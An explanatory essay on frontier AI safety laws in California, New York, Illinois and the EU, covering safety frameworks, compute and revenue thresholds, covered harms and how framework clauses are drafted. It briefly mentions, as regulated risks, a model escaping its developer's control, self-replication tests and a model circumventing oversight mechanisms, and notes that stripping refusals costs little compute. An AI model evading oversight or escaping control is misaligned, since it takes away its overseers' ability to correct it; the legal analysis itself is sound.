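# Safety frameworks and dangerous-capability tests as a model for AI law

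## What the template requires and where it came from

Frontier AI safety laws require the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models to plan for the possibility that a model contributes to a catastrophe, and to publish the plan. California enacted the first one in the United States in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union has a broader version in a code attached to its AI Act. Under the template they share, a developer writes and publishes a policy, assesses the model, takes the precautions that the policy names, and reports what happens. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. All nine included a written policy, its publication, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk. Many also required developers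 to report incidents.

### One model, from plan to incident

Suppose a company called Alder, with annual revenue of $2 billion, wants to train a model called Alder-2 using 3 × 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). The US state laws define a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a *large frontier developer* as a developer of such a model with revenue above $500 million. Alder exceeds both thresholds, so the full set of duties applies to it.

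Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), Alder starts by writing a *safety framework*, its policy for assessing and limiting *catastrophic risk*. That term means a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack with little human involvement, or escaping its developer's control. (The EU's term, *systemic risk*, is broader and includes risks such as large-scale manipulation.) For each danger, Alder sets a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which stronger precautions start. For biology, it might choose the point at which the model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a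 weapon. The framework then names the *safeguards* for a model past that threshold, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy.

Then Alder tests the model. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Alder might give planning problems to two groups of volunteers, one with Alder-2 and one with only a search engine, and compare their answers. The testers also have to do *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts to bring out the most the model can do. A model that refuses a question, or lacks the right software, can look much weaker than it is. Suppose the volunteers with Alder-2 do so much better that Alder's scientists can't rule out that the model has crossed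 the threshold. The framework then requires the safeguards, so Alder starts building them and delays the launch by two months.

At launch Alder publishes a *transparency report* with the model's intended uses and a summary of the risk assessments. Developers often include this report in a longer document called a system card. Six weeks later an intruder gets into Alder's servers, strips the filters from a copy of the model and uses it in an attack on hospital computers that injures patients. This is a *critical safety incident*. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*, a developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Investigators find that Alder never finished the security work its framework promised. The state's Attorney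 General can sue over that, for up to $1 million per violation. From 2028 Illinois will also require an *independent audit*, in which an outside body checks whether a developer has done what its framework and the law require. An auditor might have found Alder's unfinished security work before the attack.

Alder made nearly every important decision in this case, including the choice of threshold, test and safeguards. California's legislature decided which companies the law covers, which topics a framework must address and how quickly incidents must be reported. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill prescribes no particular standards but requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

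### A rule about planning

American meat plants work under the same kind of rule. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to identify the points in its process where contamination could get in, set a limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records for inspectors. The plant chooses the limits, and the department doesn't approve the plan in advance. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, named this approach and defined it by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes, which can be planning, action or results. Technology-based rules apply to action, by prescribing equipment or a method. Performance-based rules apply to results, by limiting the harm a firm may cause. *Management-based regulation* applies to planning, by requiring the firm to study its own hazards and write procedures for dealing with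 them. Stricter versions also require the firm to follow those procedures.

Other kinds of rules for Alder-2 would look different. A law could prescribe a technique, such as building in a switch that shuts down every copy of the model. A performance standard would set a legal limit on the danger itself. The version of New York's bill that passed the legislature in June 2025 came close to this by prohibiting deployment of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under a licence, Alder would need an official's permission before releasing the model, and perhaps before training it. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, and an early academic proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), listed it as an option alongside self-regulation and mandates enforced by a supervisor. Liability would apply only after somebody was hurt, relying on the fear of damages to make Alder careful. Lawyers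 would call that *ex post* (after the fact) regulation, whereas Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* classifies SB 53 as *ex ante* (before the fact). Like a licence, SB 53 acts before the harm, but it doesn't require an official's approval.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that regulating planning makes sense when a regulator can neither measure the harmful output at reasonable cost nor find one technique that fits every firm. Frontier AI meets the first condition because nobody can count catastrophes that haven't happened, and the tests used as a substitute are new. If a reliable test existed, a legislature could write a pass mark into law and would have much less need of the companies' plans. Frontier AI also meets the second condition, because the technology changes from year to year and Coglianese and Lazer count change over time as variety. The few firms at the frontier probably resemble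 one another more than the meat packers or chemical plants in Coglianese and Lazer's cases do.

The harder problem is getting a firm to carry out its plan. Coglianese and Lazer model this as a decision in two stages. In the first, the firm decides whether to plan, at a cost C. Planning reveals M, the net payoff to the firm from doing what the plan recommends. Before planning, the firm knows only the expected value, E(M). The government can attach one expected penalty, P₁, to not planning and another, P₂, to planning without following through. There are four cases:

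- E(M) − C > 0 and M > 0. The firm plans and follows through unprompted, and both penalties can be zero.
- E(M) − C < 0 but M > 0. The firm wouldn't bother to look, but would like what it found. A penalty for not planning is enough.
- E(M) − C > 0 but M < 0. The firm plans willingly, then finds that the precautions cost more than they bring in. The government has to penalise the failure to follow through.
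- E(M) − C < 0 and M < 0. The government has to enforce both stages. Coglianese and Lazer think this is likely the most common case.

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on the second case, since it requires firms to plan how to use less but not to carry out the plan. SB 53's drafters assumed something closer to the fourth, since a large frontier developer must implement and comply with its framework as well as write it. That seems the right assumption for a company whose precautions would delay a launch. It also makes P₂ important, because a firm that would lose money by following its plan has a financial reason to do so only if the expected penalty is larger than the loss.

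Letting the government force a firm to carry out a plan at a loss also makes planning less attractive, and it gives a firm that discovers an expensive but socially useful precaution a reason to keep quiet about it. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to follow through needs to be paired with at least some planning requirements, if only to make the firm's planning visible. SB 53 includes such requirements, so Alder can't skip the framework. But Alder still decides how much to promise in it, knowing that the state can hold it to whatever it writes.

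### From company policy to statute

The companies' policies came before the laws. In 2023 the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models and was then known as ARC Evals, proposed that developers commit in advance to precautions tied to what their models can do. The British government also advocated what it called "responsible capability scaling" that year. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy.

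Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at the second "AI safety level". A model would reach the third if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse over a baseline of search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of the listed tasks testing for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. It left the fourth and higher levels undefined because nobody had built such systems, and admitted that this amounted to "building the airplane while flying it".

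Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive presented the policy at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) described its structure as if-then: if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company neither deploys it nor trains a more powerful one until certain safeguards are in place. He called such policies a "prototype" for regulation, not a substitute for it, and didn't want Anthropic's text copied into statute. He hoped that governments would turn the best elements of each company's policy into testing and auditing regimes. OpenAI (2023) published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December.

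Only a few companies had safety frameworks when the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu, had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also committed not to develop or deploy a model if no precaution could keep its risks below the thresholds.

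Four more companies joined later, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. By December 2025, well after the deadline, twelve developers had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other eight signatories had not produced the document they promised, and nobody could penalise them for it. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed three of the eight, Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu, as having published nothing. Also among the eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

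The twelve published policies were also less alike than their shared vocabulary suggests. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities in only seven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the frameworks differ in how often the developer tests, how much margin it leaves between a test result and a threshold, and whether the last resort is to pause development or to delete the weights. A legislature that wants to put the frameworks into law therefore has to choose which parts to adopt.

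California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond them. It would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability and to have safety protocols in place before training began. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours, and computing providers would have had duties of their own. Penalties would have run up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30 percent after that. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. In his veto message, he called for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to prepare a report.

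Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. They took no position on any particular bill, but offered principles under the motto "trust but verify", which meant letting companies use their expertise while giving outsiders the means to check what the companies claim. They based the case for verification on two histories. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on their products, and energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally while the public debate went on without that knowledge. They said they did not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They suggested public disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release.

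Most of the statutes arrived within about a year:

- The EU Code, meaning the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its signatories define measurable risk tiers for every systemic risk they identify.
- SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, requires frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and protects employees who raise concerns.
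- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and in force from January 2027, resembles SB 53 but cuts the time for incident reports to 72 hours and makes developers register with the state, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) sets out.
- Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, also takes effect in January 2027 and is the only one of the three state laws to make independent audits compulsory.

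### Why let the companies write the plan?

The first argument for letting developers write their own rules is based on their knowledge. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, starts from the premise that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, because they employ many of the leading safety researchers and have more resources than other research institutions. A detailed rulebook would give them less reason to invest in better methods, since they would have to use the prescribed ones anyway. Coglianese and Lazer make the same point about regulation in general, and add that managers are more likely to think a rule reasonable if their own organisation wrote it.

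A company can also revise its framework in weeks, whereas a statute that names today's dangerous skills and remedies could be out of date before it is first enforced. Amodei told the 2023 summit that the general improvement of AI was predictable but the arrival of any specific skill was not. He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which each new model had some chance of gaining a dangerous new power.

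The third argument, which California's advisers relied on most, is that disclosure lets a government act before it knows whether the fears about AI are right. Bommasani and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific report, in which a government that acts early may impose useless measures and one that waits for proof may wait too long. They judged the available tests of AI capabilities "nascent and ad hoc", which makes the dilemma worse. Disclosure imposes a comparatively small burden if the fears are wrong and leaves a record for later laws if they are right. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same people, describes this as the central purpose of SB 53. There is some reason to think it can work. To show that the danger from biological weapons had grown between their draft of March 2025 and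 their final text, Bommasani and colleagues relied largely on the companies' own publications, including Anthropic's statement that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Those publications were voluntary, though, and a company can stop publishing when the news gets bad.

The obvious worry is that firms are writing their own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that nothing in SB 53 prevents a large company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company that has promised more can drop the promise by publishing a new version of its framework. The group also objects that a developer who finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market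 has no duty to reduce it. That is true if the developer's framework commits it to nothing, but developers must do whatever their own frameworks commit them to do. *From Principles to Rules* is confident in developers' expertise, but it also warns that market pressure will probably lead them to spend too little on safety.

The frameworks themselves give the worry some support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve of them, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that combined the best practice of all its peers would have scored 54 percent on the study's scale, three times the median. The political history supports the worry too. CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed and those mirroring industry practice became law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports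 that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and noted that its requirements largely matched what the company already did.

The duty still has force. A developer that breaks its own safety policy in California now risks a lawsuit, whereas before 2026 it risked some embarrassment. It is unclear whether this will lead companies to keep their promises or to make smaller ones, and the two-stage model gives reasons to expect some of each. A lot depends on verification. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, so a developer in California has to disclose what part outside evaluators played but doesn't have to use any.

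## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Alder owed all of its duties because it planned to use 3 × 10^26 operations for Alder-2 and had $2 billion in revenue. With different thresholds for computation and revenue, the same statute could apply to two companies or to several dozen.

### The tests in force

The 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies only to a *foundation model*, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. A company becomes a *frontier developer* once it begins a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so the law can apply before the model is finished. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost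 the same definitions. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that California has no such exemption.

A frontier developer's duties then depend on its revenue. If it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has the full set of duties. A smaller developer must publish a short transparency report with details such as release date, languages and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a safety framework or a summary of risk assessments. Under the California statute, even a frontier developer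 with no revenue has these lighter duties, although CSIS treats the revenue threshold as a condition of coverage. The lighter duties are weak, though, because the main civil penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers.

The EU sets its threshold ten times lower. The European Commission's *Article 51* places a general-purpose model in the top tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The AI Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. In the notification, the developer may argue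 that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

### Counting the operations

A rule of thumb settles most cases:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and a parameter is a weight. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. The formula counts only *active* parameters because many large models use only some of their weights to process each token.

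The formula gives 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with 200 billion active parameters and 60 trillion training tokens, which is enough for the EU's top tier but not for the American laws. With 400 billion active parameters and the same data, the total is 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds both thresholds. A smaller model with 49 billion active parameters would reach the EU threshold at about 34 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large training run. It would reach the American threshold only at about 340 trillion tokens, an implausible amount.

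The state laws add the computing for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to that of the original training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer trains it on the results, so some of the computing is used to generate the attempts. Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model has it generate 50 trillion tokens of attempts, at two operations per parameter per token, and then trains it on the best 10 trillion. The extra training brings the total to 8.4 × 10^25 operations, and generating the attempts brings it to 1.04 × 10^26, above the American threshold. The statutes count "computing for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes generating the attempts, but the wording isn't explicit. The EU's guidelines more explicitly count all computing that contributes directly to changes in the weights, including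 the generation of synthetic data, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports.

Sometimes a different company does the later training. The state laws define a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", so a firm that lightly fine-tunes a copy of Alder-2 has a good argument that it isn't one. The wording leaves some doubt, because the model's total still includes the original run. In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Alder-2 that would be 10^26 FLOP. A company that exceeds this threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's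 *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less compute than the threshold.

### What outsiders can tell

Many developers don't publish these figures, so outsiders estimate them. According to CSIS, in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU's threshold covers about eighteen models and the American one covers three, from two companies.

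Someone who knows a model's parameter and token counts can use the formula above. Another method starts from the hardware, and the European Commission's guidelines (2025) have an annex on each. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second. If the chips reach 40 percent of that speed in practice, the run uses 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30 percent, it uses 7.8 × 10^25. Outsiders usually have to guess this percentage, and a modest error can move their estimate across a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

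A regulator can therefore use such estimates to decide which developers to question and to gauge roughly how many models a proposed threshold would cover. The estimates can't prove that a model near the threshold is over it, and a model's absence from the list is even weaker evidence that it is under. Epoch's list of three models includes none from Anthropic. Yet CSIS also describes the restricted release in April 2026 of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly explored government review of models before release. Either Mythos took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and the US threshold misses a model that alarmed the government, or it took more and Epoch's count omits it.

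A law can instead get the compute figure from the developer. The EU requires developers to notify regulators of systemic-risk models and requires a published list of those models. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements and will publish the names of those that file, but the statutes require these statements to include ownership and contact details, not compute. Neither these two states nor California requires the compute figure in transparency reports. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a yearly review whose criteria include having definitions that outsiders can verify. Requiring developers to give the regulator a compute figure in confidence would help with that.

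### What a compute line misses

Compute has several advantages as a trigger. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and a run of 10^26 FLOP is so expensive that a threshold at that level spares nearly every university and start-up. More compute also tends to make a model more capable. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. Compute is a fair predictor at any one moment, but a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. Better methods produce the same capabilities with less compute, so dangerous models can appear below the threshold, while growing training budgets push ordinary models above it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites unnamed analysts who expect about 30 models over 10^26 FLOP by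 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 would probably be well behind the frontier.

Newsom raised the first problem when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. One can reply that the threshold determines who has to look for danger, not which models are dangerous. New abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, and reports about those models give a legislature some warning before cheaper ones catch up. The threshold can therefore be useful even if it misses some dangerous models, provided the gap is long enough for somebody to act on the warning.

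SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold and is open to the same objection. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Specialised models can also fall outside the law. For example, a model trained only on biological data isn't a foundation model under the statute, since its training data isn't broad, so the law doesn't cover it however much compute it used.

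*Distillation*, training a small model on a large one's output, is hard to regulate by counting operations. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above writes a trillion tokens, and its developer uses them, with four trillion others, to train a 30-billion-parameter model. Writing the text takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP and training the small model takes 9 × 10^23. The total is about a sixth of the EU's line and under 2 percent of the American one. The small model may have much of the large one's skill, but only a rule that also counted the large model's training would cover it.

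An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a second tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS thinks the release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, in January 2025 probably prompted the clause. It suggests that the clause was dropped because it would miss small, powerful models made by other techniques. Under the EU's guidelines, a smaller variant counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from met the test, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. That rule concerns the AI Act's basic tier, which starts at 10^23 FLOP, but a drafter could write the same rule for the top tier.

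Foreign *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, also make state laws harder to enforce. Crowell & Moring reads the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. But a laboratory in China with no American office might ignore a lawsuit, and copies of its model would keep running on other people's computers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers, so a company that only hosts the copies has no duties under either law.

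### Revenue, capability and designation

Revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is, but legislators use it to spare small firms the cost of compliance, and it appears in a company's accounts. Earlier bills used the cost of training. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both applied to models with more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check training costs, which fall as computing gets cheaper. Legislators raised California's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025).

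The revenue test misses a developer that has a powerful model but little revenue. Imagine that Birch, a start-up with $3 billion from investors and no product, trains a model as capable as Alder-2. Birch needs no safety framework. If it starts selling in March and takes in $900 million by December, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a big company from avoiding the test by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary, but it doesn't cover Birch. Spending would be a better test here. Michigan's pending bill, HB 4668, covers a model that cost over $5 million in compute if its developer spent over $100 million on models in the previous twelve months. That would cover Birch, but also a cheap model from a company that spends heavily.

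A capability test would target the danger directly, and the EU's legal definition starts with capabilities. But a developer can't measure what a model can do until much of the training is done, and the duty to plan should begin earlier. The test is also somewhat circular, because a company would have to run good evaluations to find out whether the law requires it to run evaluations. A company that tested carelessly might conclude that it was exempt.

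Designation lets officials deal with the exceptions. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the model's parameters, training data and compute. Officials could use this power to cover an efficient model, a distilled one or one from a company like Birch. But designation is slow, because officials have to notice the model and gather evidence, and thousands of people may have downloaded it by then. A developer also can't be sure when it starts training whether its model will be designated.

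California chose not to give its officials this kind of power. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, although a draft quoted by CSIS barred adding less well-resourced developers without new legislation. Under the final text, the Department of Technology recommends changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the EU's thresholds itself through a delegated act. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's limited scope but argues that the law's value will depend partly on whether California keeps the definition of "frontier" up to date. For a new law, a compute threshold combined with a designation power looks better than either one alone. With a threshold,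 most companies know in advance whether they are covered, and officials can use the designation power to correct the cases the threshold gets wrong.

### Which harms count

A covered developer has to plan only for the harms in the law's definition. The three states limit their definitions to loss of control, expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks or certain crimes that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. The crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft. According to CSIS, SB 53 added loss of control to the harms covered in American legislation. SB 53 also set the threshold for deaths and injuries at 50, while other bills had used 100.

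The definition has some odd gaps. Help with a cyberattack doesn't count when a person directs the model, although help with a weapon does. If a criminal gang uses Alder-2 to find the weak points in a hospital's network and then directs the attack step by step, the harm may fall outside the definition even if many patients die. The harm must also come from a single incident, so ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each might not qualify, even though together they would cost $2 billion. The laws also exclude falls in share prices and information that a user could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

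The EU's definition of systemic risk is much wider. It covers reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole" that can spread at scale. CSIS notes that the EU Code therefore includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which none of the state laws cover. The EU's definition of a serious incident is also wider, including the death of one person and serious harm to the environment.

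A developer that sells in both markets has to consider the longer list anyway, but that list is harder to turn into capability thresholds. A company can describe the point at which a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen. It is much less clear where persuasion becomes manipulation, or how much harm to fundamental rights is too much, and a vague threshold gives the developer more room to decide that its model hasn't crossed it.

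## Writing the duty to publish and follow a safety framework

The topics that a safety framework must cover are now fairly standard. The verbs used to impose the duty vary more, and whether a regulator can act on the finished document depends largely on those verbs.

### What a framework has to cover

Illinois based much of SB 315 on the California and New York laws, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, and the three lists of topics are nearly the same. The engrossed bill (the text with the first chamber's amendments written in) from the Illinois General Assembly has ten. The developer must describe how it approaches:

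- incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices"
- defining capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying precautions on the basis of those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and precautions when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally"
- using third parties to assess the risks and test whether the precautions work
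- revising the framework, including what would trigger a revision
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and insiders
- identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them
- setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens
- managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms"

The duty to consider internal use matters because a company may use a model for months before selling it. During that time the model may write the company's code and run inside its systems, with no customers to notice a problem. But Illinois doesn't define "extensively", so Alder could argue that a trial by fifty of its engineers needs no review.

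None of the ten topics requires the developer to state how much risk it would accept, or to hold back a model that exceeds that level. The EU Code goes further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to satisfy the Code, has a section on deciding whether the risk left after all precautions is acceptable, with a safety margin. The Code's first commitment, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. A European regulator can therefore measure a framework against the state of the art as well as the developer's own promises. The closest equivalent in the American laws is the item on standards and best practices, which a developer can satisfy by describing its approach to them.

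Illinois gives developers longer to prepare than California or New York. Its framework duty begins in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm also thinks the three states have effectively set a national standard, since developers will operate the same models everywhere. If developers write one document for all three states, the strictest state's wording will shape it.

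### Approaching, handling and complying

California's bill digest, reproduced by the legislation tracker Plural, calls for a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the listed topics. Illinois also uses "approaches". New York's framework "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

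A company can describe an approach in one sentence. On outside evaluation, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That describes an approach, but it's hard to see how OpenAI could breach it, because "may" leaves the company free not to seek any input. A New York official could at least object that the sentence lacks detail. The verb "handles" also suggests an existing practice more than an intention, although a court might see no difference.

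The softer wording fits the California legislature's aim, which its findings in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) describe as "more transparency". The findings add that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". New York's original RAISE Act was firmer. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it called for a "safety and security protocol" that specified protections against critical harm, detailed the testing procedures and designated senior people to oversee compliance. Lawmakers later replaced the protocol with California's framework.

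New York and Illinois follow California in holding developers to their own frameworks, and both require developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" them. *Implement* means putting the plan into operation, while *comply with* also covers a company that sets up a good process and then skips it for one urgent launch. Illinois lists failure to comply with the framework as a separate violation from failure to publish one. This is the safer way to draft the duty, because otherwise a company that published an excellent plan and ignored it could argue that it had done all the law required.

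The laws also ban false safety claims. The Illinois text prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban applies to statements outside the framework itself, so a claim in an executive's interview or a company's blog post could violate it.

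### One risk, two clauses

Suppose Alder has to explain how it protects the weights of its models. Its lawyers propose this clause:

> Alder takes the security of its model weights seriously and maintains industry-leading protections appropriate to the level of risk.

Its security team proposes another:

> Alder will not deploy a model that has reached its biological threshold until (a) every export of the weights needs approval from two employees on different teams, and a log records both names; (b) an outside firm has tried to steal the weights within the past six months; and (c) Alder has fixed every weakness that the firm rated severe. The chief security officer will sign a statement that these conditions hold. If one of them lapses after launch, Alder will restore it within 14 days or withdraw the model.

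| An inspector's question | The lawyers' clause | The security team's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Apparently all of them | Those past the biological threshold |
| What had to be in place on launch day? | No way to tell | Two-person approval, a recent break-in test and repairs |
| Which records should exist? | None in particular | The export log, the test report and the signed statement |
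| Who is responsible? | Nobody by name or office | The chief security officer |
| How long may a lapse last? | No way to tell | 14 days |
| Were the protections adequate? | Only experts could argue it out | Still open, but the inspector can see what they were |

Suppose an intruder steals one engineer's password and exports a copy of Alder-2. Under the security team's clause, the inspector asks for the log, finds one name or none beside the export, and has proof of a breach that afternoon. The inspector could also have asked for the break-in test months before the theft. Under the lawyers' clause, the state would need expert evidence about what protections were appropriate, and Alder would bring its own experts. The words "industry-leading" might give the state a second route, because the claim could be misleading if Alder's security was far worse than its competitors'. Alder would reply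 that it believed the claim in good faith.

A precise clause can still be weak. "Alder requires a password to open the folder containing the weights" is easy to check, but the password would stop almost nobody. Still, a reader can see that the clause is weak, and an official or journalist can ask why Alder doesn't do more.

### Redactions and revisions

The rules on redaction mostly address the concern that publishing a company's security arrangements would help attackers. Illinois lets a developer black out what it needs to hide to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of the redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the hidden text for five years. Alder could therefore name the system that holds its export log, black out the name in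 the published version, and remain bound by the full clause. It would struggle to justify redacting the two-person rule itself, since a thief gains little from knowing about it.

The developer initially decides what to redact, though, without needing anyone's approval. Illinois partly makes up for this by giving the outside auditor the unredacted versions. In Europe the public may see less to begin with. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of the framework it keeps under the EU Code, while in California the same document is the framework itself.

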